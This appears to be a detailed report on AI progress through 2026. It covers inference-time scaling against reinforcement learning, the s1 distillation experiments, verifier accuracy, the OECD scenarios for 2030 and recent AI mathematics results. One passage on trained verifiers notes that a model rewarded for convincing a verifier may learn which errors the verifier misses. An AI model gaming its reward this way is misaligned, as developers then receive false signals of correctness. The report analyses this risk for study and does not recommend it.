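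The best models' errors must cluster in particular families. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 answers (four tries at each of four variants) right only about 61% of the time, and the best models did much better than that. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on those with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can catch an arithmetic slip in its chain of thought, but if it misreads the picture at the start, each further step builds on that error.

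These results probably make the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. The team kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and it looked for failures that people would find shocking. The exam is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use. It also can't show that the models don't reason, since counting mugs in a photograph takes very little reasoning. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so systems can evidently help with such work even if they make mistakes like misreading a neon sign.

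### From test scores to useful work

An unreliable model can still be useful if its good answers are easy to recognise, as they are when software can check a proof. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds has no such check, and by the time it notices a mistake, the money may be gone. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point about automated and time-sensitive work, where people need to be confident that a model will succeed every time.

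The 2026 edition also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. One cause is contamination, which raises scores without making a model better at new work. Another is that most tests are in English, so they may overstate what a model can do in other languages.

Bengio and colleagues' October update reports that models won gold medals in mathematics in 2025, but the best model in one study that year completed only 12% of open-ended tasks on the web, such as planning a trip or buying something. Another study found that only 5% of AI systems built for a specific task, and 40% of general-purpose language models, made it into regular use in organisations. The web figure measures what a model could do, and models have improved a lot since then. The adoption figures also depend on budgets,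 management and whether employees want the tool, so better reasoning alone wouldn't necessarily raise them.

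## How much of the gain comes from computing power spent on each answer?

Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. They don't estimate how much each contributes. They count the extra computing power as a post-training technique in their list of key developments, but in the executive summary they credit it separately with "particularly large performance gains" in mathematics, software engineering and science.

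The division matters because gains that depend on longer answers add to the cost of every question.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose better approaches and make fewer mistakes, so it uses a given number of tokens better. It also teaches the model to write much longer answers. Comparing an ordinary model's short answers with a reasoning model's long ones mixes these two effects. To separate them, a researcher would want to test both models at both lengths. But an ordinary model usually stops early, and it hasn't learned to make good use of extra tokens.

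Trends over time don't help much to isolate the effect of inference compute either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began to scale inference compute, use more reinforcement learning and have models write reasoning tokens within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, so something else may have contributed.

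### What a tenfold increase buys

For a given model and test, researchers often summarise the effect of inference-time compute with the relation

$$S = a + b\log_{10}C.$$

Here *S* is the score in percent and *C* is the compute per answer, as a multiple of a starting amount. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so *a* is the score at the starting amount. The slope *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds, and a doubling adds about 0.3*b*.

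*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) describes a rise in score from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute as fairly common on tests that depend on reasoning. That makes *b*, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, 30 points. A model that starts at 20% would therefore reach 50% with 10 times the compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the formula gives an impossible score of 110%.

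The relation therefore holds only over a middle range. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the full curve looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at the bottom, fairly straight in the middle and flat again near the top. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows such curves for several ordinary models on MATH and on programming contest problems.

Brute force can produce the same shape. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, it will succeed about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. A straight line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence that a model is thinking well. Forethought's article offers only an educated guess that o1 does better than brute force.

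Training can raise *a*, so the model scores higher at every length, or make the line steeper. It can also extend the range over which the line holds, so a model that gained nothing beyond 1,000 tokens might keep improving up to 30,000. This last effect is the main reason it is hard to divide credit between training and inference compute, because the gain requires both the training and the extra tokens.

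### A model trained on 1,000 examples

Bengio and colleagues illustrate inference scaling with a chart of a small research model called s1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would produce a strong reasoning model whose scores rise with more inference-time compute. They used no reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, and collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question.

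The team removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. It chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. It then trained the Qwen model to imitate Gemini's text, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions correct, but the team kept the incorrect ones because it wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

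Training one model on another's output is called distillation. It is cheap partly because someone else has already paid to train the teacher model, so the full cost of s1's abilities includes more than its own 26 minutes of training.

Muennighoff and colleagues controlled how long s1 thinks with a method they call budget forcing. When the model reaches a limit, a program inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the chain, the program replaces that marker with the word "Wait" when the model generates it. In one example, s1 first counts two letters r in "raspberry". After the "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

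The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model and setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, stopping by itself | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, one "Wait" | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| s1, two | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1, four | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |

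Accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at six extensions of the model's chain of thought. Too many extensions can send the model into a repetitive loop, and the chain of thought can't exceed the amount of text the model can process at once.

The gain from lengthening is also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores can change noticeably between runs with identical settings, because small numerical differences grow over thousands of tokens.

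These results show how easily the formula can mislead. On AIME 2024, s1 used an average of 6,109 thinking tokens when it stopped by itself and 7,320 when it scored 56.7%. The slope between those two points is

$$b=\frac{56.7-50.0}{\log_{10}(7320/6109)}\approx 85\ \text{points per tenfold increase},$$

which would take the model from 50% to 135% with ten times the tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues covered a wider range by cutting the thinking short in a variant of s1 that they had trained to follow token limits. The table gives the variant's average number of thinking tokens and its AIME 2024 score.

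| Thinking tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 2,048 | 30.0 |
| 4,031 | 33.3 |
| 5,664 | 33.3 |
| 6,330 | 40.0 |

The slope is about 46 points for a tenfold increase over the whole range, but about 20 without the first row. A limit of 1,024 tokens probably stopped the model before it had worked out most of the problems, so the steepest part of the curve shows the harm from interrupting it. The chart in the 2026 edition also combines shortened and lengthened answers. Bengio and colleagues write in the caption that more computing time leads to "substantially better results", but don't mention that the curve flattens.

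Using more tokens doesn't always improve scores. When the team told s1 to think briefly, it used 8,033 tokens and scored 30.0%. When the team told it to think for a long time and double-check, it used 9,651 tokens and scored 36.7%. With no instruction, it used fewer tokens than in either case and scored 50.0%. In another test, the team generated new answers until one fit within a length limit, and tighter limits gave better scores. This is probably because s1 writes short answers when it finds the right approach at once and long ones when it has gone wrong and is trying to recover.

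The s1 experiments also show that training matters. Without this training, the Qwen model could not catch up with s1 even by voting among 64 answers. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a new version, s1.1, on the same questions with chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with s1's 26.7%, and adding "Wait" once or twice didn't change its score. Better examples added 23 points, while forcing the original s1 to continue four times had added 10. However, R1's examples may also have taught the model to write longer chains by default.

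Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the ability to reason was already present after pre-training and that their 1,000 examples only activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes a later account of s1, makes the same claim more firmly. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the 1,000 raised the AIME 2024 score by only one problem, which fits this view. But training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of just 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered too.

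### Two attempts to divide the credit

Anson Ho, who later helped write the 2026 edition, and Arden Berg made the first attempt in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to scores within one family of models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute the ordinary model had used.

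The estimate for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was about nine. Estimates across several tests and models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around ten.

Ho and Berg separated the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Under that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further improvement from switching extended thinking on measures the effect of inference scaling. Each contributed roughly half of the total gain. The two gains multiply, so if the total is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, each is equivalent to about a threefold increase.

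However, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking, so some of the half credited to training came from longer answers. Ho and Berg acknowledge this and add that Anthropic may have made other improvements between the two models. They consider their estimates highly uncertain but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) used the same data and allowed for the difference in answer length. He drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different token counts and extended it down to Claude 3.5's count. The gap between the line and Claude 3.5's score at that point is the gain from training, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version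 of AIME.

| Test | Training at equal length, in points | Longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's method is better for measuring the effect of training at equal length, but the shares he calculates still depend on one pair of models and on the assumption that one came from the other. His straight-line fit is also doubtful for the practice AIME, where scores start near zero, but he still found that longer answers contributed much more when he tried S-shaped curves.

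The more serious problem is how to divide gains that need both training and inference compute. On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 gained 28 points by using up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord recognises that training taught the model to use them productively, but his calculation attributes all 28 points to inference. If Claude 3.5 would have gained nothing from 30 times the tokens, the full 34-point improvement over it depended on training. Training's share could then be anything from 18% to 100%, depending on how one counts, and the data can't settle which figure is right. Under either count, most of the improvement was available only to users who paid for much longer answers.

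The shares also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising this limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast they appear to improve.

### How far can more reinforcement learning go?

Ord's analysis of Claude covers the step from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he asks what happens when developers add more reinforcement learning after that. His main evidence is two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, which plot the AIME score against compute for reinforcement learning and against compute per answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement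 learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The slope for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep. If *k* is an increase in inference compute and *R* is the increase in reinforcement learning that gives the same gain, then

$$\frac{b}{2}\log_{10}R=b\log_{10}k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=k^2.$$

Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord found a similar pattern in later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

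Reinforcement learning was at first an efficient way to improve models, because it used so little compute compared with pre-training. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training, whereas using three times as many tokens would triple the compute used for every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord believed that leading companies were close to that point. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a preprint of the analysis, concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will need many times more reasoning tokens.

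Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference often looks like the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, which Ord's exchange rate doesn't capture. Taken literally, the rate implies that a model could make up for a 10,000-fold cut in reinforcement learning by writing a hundred times as much, which seems unlikely if the model has never learned to use long chains of thought.

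Epoch AI also considers the evidence thin, since it consists of a few points on charts without numbers. In one study of smaller training runs, changing the reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope. A similar improvement on OpenAI's curve would make the two slopes roughly equal and cut Ord's figure of 10,000 to about 100. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether those companies have achieved this, but they had good reasons to try once reinforcement learning became expensive.

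Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection to Ord. A model will use more tokens to complete a ten-hour programming job than to fix a typing error, but a person would also need more time and charge more. Redwood Research therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a human would charge. If a new model handles bigger tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, its longer output doesn't make it less competitive with people. This is a sensible way to judge AI agents, though it matters less for AIME, whose problems stay about the same size.

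### Falling prices

On a logarithmic curve, each further gain of *b* points requires ten times as much spending per answer, but the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

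If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, a result that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in about 11 months. Offsetting the thirtyfold cost of Claude 3.7's longest answers would take about 16 months. If the cost falls fivefold a year, those times become about 17 and 25 months.

Individual cases can differ widely from the average. In Epoch AI's September example, the cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, while a steady 13-fold annual rate would have given a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

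These figures weaken Ord's argument that inference scaling imposes a lasting cost. A given level of ability may be expensive at first, as it was for o3's larger ARC-AGI run, and cheap a year or two later. But anyone who wants the best available result still has to pay the high initial price. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Total spending can also rise while prices fall, if people ask more questions or give models longer tasks.

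The comparison also doesn't mean that inference scaling itself is becoming more effective. Prices fall because of better chips, competition, more efficient software, and training that lets models use fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A better model had replaced much of the extra inference, which an analysis of o4-mini alone would have missed.

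The price of reaching a given benchmark score may also fall faster than the price of useful work. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but, as Epoch AI notes, seem more brittle overall.

### The return of pre-training

Ord's first October analysis starts from the view that pre-training scaling had stalled. Some evidence from 2025 supported this, as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on several tests even though OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Bengio and colleagues were more careful in the 2026 edition, writing that more compute for initial training was still improving capabilities.

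Stronger evidence for pre-training came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a record of its base models' pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions, the loss and the related measure called perplexity are

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^L.$$

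A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in compute normally reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

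OpenAI measured these models before post-training and without a chain of thought, so longer answers can't explain the improvement. The improvement could come from larger training runs, better data or better methods. The record covers one company and one kind of text, and a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into points on a mathematics or science test. The record therefore doesn't show how much of 2026's progress came from pre-training.

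Crediting the gain only to reinforcement learning and inference looks incomplete, because a better base model can raise scores at every answer length. If Muennighoff and colleagues are right that pre-training supplies most of the ability to reason, a better base model also gives reinforcement learning more ability to build on and makes longer answers more useful.

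## How far does the 2026 edition think inference scaling changes the course of AI?

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues treat inference scaling as an established way to improve AI. They write that reasoning systems have become mainstream since January 2025 and that several developers now use inference scaling. But they don't conclude that it has put AI on a faster course, or on any particular course. They think larger training runs still improve models, and that progress up to 2030 could stop, slow down, continue or speed up.

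In their chapter on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress. They treat inference scaling as one way to use compute, which adds to the gains from training. They estimate that the compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, training datasets about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms between twofold and sixfold. As in January 2025, they give no growth rate for the compute a model uses per answer, although they credit inference scaling with much of the past year's progress.

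The figures for training compute aren't fully consistent either. The key points at the start of the chapter say it could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. At a fivefold increase per year, 125-fold growth would take three years and 3,000-fold growth about five.

Inference scaling also makes forecasting harder, because a model's abilities are no longer fixed once training ends. Working step by step can bring out an ability suddenly. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work in steps, rather than improving gradually as models grew.

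Investment plans don't show which kind of scaling companies expect to pay off. Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion, but data centres can serve training, inference and research, and research takes up most of AI companies' compute spending. The compute to train a leading model costs about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues expect that to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. They note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, so a technically successful training run may still not be worth the money.

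### Will the gains spread beyond mathematics and programming?

Bengio and colleagues' main doubt about reasoning techniques is that most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics and programming. Experts disagree on whether the gains will carry over to other fields, and the 2026 edition calls for more tests in areas such as legal and scientific reasoning. The executive summary nevertheless lists science among the subjects with particularly large gains. The two statements are compatible if the gains in science are mostly on exam questions with known answers, such as those in GPQA Diamond, rather than on open-ended work such as deciding which experiment to run next.

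The technical supplement at the end of the chapter explains why the gains might not extend to all kinds of tasks. Reasoning training relies on automatic checks, and nobody has a reliable one for creative writing, strategic planning or the search for scientific hypotheses. A model trained on its own unchecked output may undergo "model collapse", in which mistakes from one round of training enter the data for the next and compound.

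According to the supplement, developers trained reasoning models on millions of self-generated chains of thought "where each step could be verified". This overstates how much checking the method needs, since in its simplest form a program checks only the final answer. If checking the outcome is enough, developers can use the method for more kinds of work, such as weather forecasting, where the steps are hard to check but the forecast is easy to compare with the next day's weather. For some kinds of work, however, the outcome takes years to arrive.

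Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) at the OECD are more pessimistic than Bengio and colleagues. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, they write that gains from reasoning "appear to be less generalisable than gains from pretraining". Pretraining uses text on nearly every subject, so it plausibly helps with nearly all of them at once.

They also compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on AIME questions and 86% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 42% and 70%. Yet users did not prefer GPT-5 on a website where people choose between two models' answers. One explanation is that better mathematics doesn't improve everyday answers. But users also disliked GPT-5's more reserved tone, and some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted suspected that many people never ask the kind of question on which GPT-5 had improved.

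Another test gives some reason for optimism. It uses clearly specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, ranging from industrial engineering to nursing, that are very different from competition mathematics. Expert graders judged a leading system's work to be at least as good as a professional's 47.6% of the time. However, nobody reports how the same model would have done without reasoning training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training was responsible for it.

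Hobbs and colleagues also list how long a task AI could complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For a future in which progress stalls, they double the 2025 values. Halving those figures gives 2025 values of about 90 minutes for hard mathematics problems and about 90 seconds for using a computer to reach a specific goal, a sixtyfold difference. The main reason for this gap seems more likely to be trouble with reading a screen and recovering from slips than difficulty in checking answers, because a program can often tell whether a file is in the right folder.

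### Training a model to do the checking

Bengio and colleagues describe a possible remedy called a trained verifier, a separate model that learns to judge answers that no program can check. For example, a developer could collect legal memos that experienced lawyers have graded and train the verifier to predict the grades. The verifier would then score new memos from the model being trained, in place of an answer key or software tests.

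This depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. A completed sudoku can be checked in a minute, even if it took an hour to solve. In a legal memo, it's fairly easy to check that the cited cases exist and support the claims made about them. It is much harder to judge whether the argument will persuade a court, and a verifier may be no better at that than the model that wrote the memo.

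A fairly accurate verifier can still be a poor teacher on hard problems. Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The share of accepted answers that are actually right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are right. That share drops to 50% if the model is right in one attempt out of ten, and to about 8% if it is right in one out of a hundred. Nearly all of the reward then goes to wrong answers on the problems where the developer hopes to teach the model something new.

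Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for convincing the verifier may learn which errors the verifier misses, making false acceptances more common. Developers can respond by having experts mark new samples and retraining the verifier, but that brings back some of the cost of human marking. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of verifiers in such fields as "largely theoretical", which was a fair description of the public evidence at the time.

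### Four scenarios built on the same technique

The 2026 edition gives four scenarios for 2030 rather than a single forecast. The OECD developed them with the report's writers, and Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible. The last two columns of the table come from the full paper by Hobbs and colleagues and show the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time.

| Scenario | What happens with reasoning systems | How task length grows | Task length in mid-2030 |
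|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | More powerful reasoning systems bring diminishing returns, and so do larger training runs | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | More inference and training still help, but reasoning doesn't generalise as well as developers hoped | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | More powerful reasoning systems keep bringing rapid gains, together with larger training runs and new algorithms | It keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days |
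| Progress accelerates | Developers scale inference and training at least as fast as before, and AI helps to build better AI | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month |

Developers use inference scaling in all four scenarios, so a policymaker can't tell from its success so far which one to expect. The scenarios differ in how much each further increase in compute helps and in how far the benefits reach. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variant of the stalled future, "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI keeps getting better at coding and mathematics but the improvement doesn't generalise well beyond its training data. Inference scaling would then keep producing impressive scores without changing most people's work.

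Returns from reasoning training could fall soon because developers started from a small base. Hobbs and colleagues expect that the compute used for it can grow at its recent rate only until it approaches the total compute available for training, perhaps in 2026. Ord similarly argues that scaling reinforcement learning took little extra compute mainly while it made up a small part of the total. But even disappointing gains from reasoning training would make a complete stall less likely.

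The scenarios also differ in factors other than inference scaling. Investment could fall, electricity could run short, or researchers could find a new method as important as the ones behind today's models. Acceleration depends largely on AI speeding up AI research. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked whether AI could, within the next few years, make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in general, gave it 8%.

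The OECD assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, but when Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what level of performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. Bengio and colleagues leave this out and report little consensus on the most likely path. The experts had low confidence in their predictions, so the omission isn't seriously misleading, but a reader of the 2026 edition could easily think the experts considered a stall as likely as steady progress.

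The OECD scenarios also aren't independent of the report. The OECD interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and six senior advisers to the 2026 edition, among them Stuart Russell.

The "days" in the OECD's numbers are easy to misread. At the end of 2025, the best systems could complete software tasks of just over two hours about half the time. Starting from 2.25 hours in October 2025 and doubling every seven months, the length reaches 2.25 × 2⁸ = 576 hours by mid-2030. That is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or 72 eight-hour working days, which would take a person more than three months.

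In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that its time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Under Hobbs and colleagues' assumptions, even the accelerating scenario would have reached only about nine hours by then. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks are different, but AI has clearly passed the stalled scenario's four hours in software. Progress could still stall later at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau as one possibility.

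### The forecast for FrontierMath

Bengio and colleagues are more specific about mathematics, citing a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems" by 2027 and 75% by 2030. At the time, GPT-5 had the best score in Epoch AI's own tests, about 25%.

There were already signs in October 2025 that this might be too slow. *AI in math*, a collection of Epoch AI's research on the subject, reports that as of that month, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, though no single model could do this reliably. Better training and more inference-time compute can both turn occasional successes into regular ones.

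Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems, and 38% on Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally hard ones. The 50% score was only five points below what the experts had expected by 2027. Both scores predate Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of the test.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a top score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Some of the rise since GPT-5.4 Pro probably comes from the better answer key. OpenAI also took its best result across all effort settings, so users who choose a faster setting may get worse results. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would presumably also solve more than 75% of the easier ones, so AI has very likely passed both of the experts' thresholds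 before 2027.

OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark doesn't explain this. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the same set. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 55% on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI and 25% on those OpenAI could see.

The experts were therefore much too cautious about mathematics, the field where they had the most evidence about reasoning models. This doesn't show that experts are equally wrong about law or medicine, because the training method works best in mathematics, and a forecast based on average progress across subjects would likely be too low there.

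### "Novel insight" and the unit distance problem

A table in the 2026 edition lists what most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" (combining many ideas or steps). On 20 May 2026, less than four months after the edition came out, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about a problem he posed in 1946.

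The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points.

Rescaling the grid gives more pairs at distance one. In a grid with spacing one, each inner point has 12 others at distance exactly five. Four lie along its row and column, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into one, so the number of pairs at distance one rises to about 6*n*. Larger grids allow distances that occur even more often, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but very slowly.

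Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. In precise terms, for every ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs stays below

$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once *n* is large enough. To disprove it, someone has to show that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. Checking a few examples by computer can't do this, because the claim is about infinitely many values of *n*. It takes a general argument, and one for a conclusion that most people working on the problem had no reason to expect.

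Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes two mathematicians on the result. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself". In January he had appeared on an Epoch AI podcast titled "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time".

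For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. Scientific American reports that in September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite at some points.

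Software has certified that proof in the language Lean, but its origin is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. Whether he is right affects how much of the insight was the model's own, but not whether the proof is correct.

In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof. The proof was formalized in Lean one day after the models found it, which shows how little effort reliable checking now takes in mathematics.

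The entry on novel insight was a reasonable summary of expert opinion in late 2025, but it is out of date for mathematics. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Signs from other fields

These proofs provide little evidence about Bengio and colleagues' main doubt, because they come from the subject where reasoning models were already strongest. The test results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra cover more fields. The table shows the percentage scores of Astra and OpenAI's previous leading model.

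| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing tasks | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, medical questions | 60.5 | 63.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

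The largest gain is in science done on a computer. This is an encouraging sign that reasoning will spread beyond mathematics, though a program can often check the results in this kind of work. The gains in medicine, design and the life sciences are small. A higher score on HealthBench is also harder to interpret because another model grades the answers.

This pattern fits the idea that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check, but is far from proving it. The tests have different scales, so a two-point gain on one may mean more than a ten-point gain on another. The comparison also covers only two models from one company, and they differ in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. For law, one of the fields that Bengio and colleagues name, the only evidence in the announcement is praise from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has its own reasons to recommend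 such tools.

Better measurements will be hard to get. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one familiar feature, such as easy grading or short tasks. If so, finding out how far the gains have spread will take longer than finding out how good AI had become at mathematics.

### How the wording changed from report to report

The three reports describe inference scaling with growing confidence, but their forecasts don't become more confident with it.

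| Report | Inference scaling and training | Future progress |
|---|---|---|
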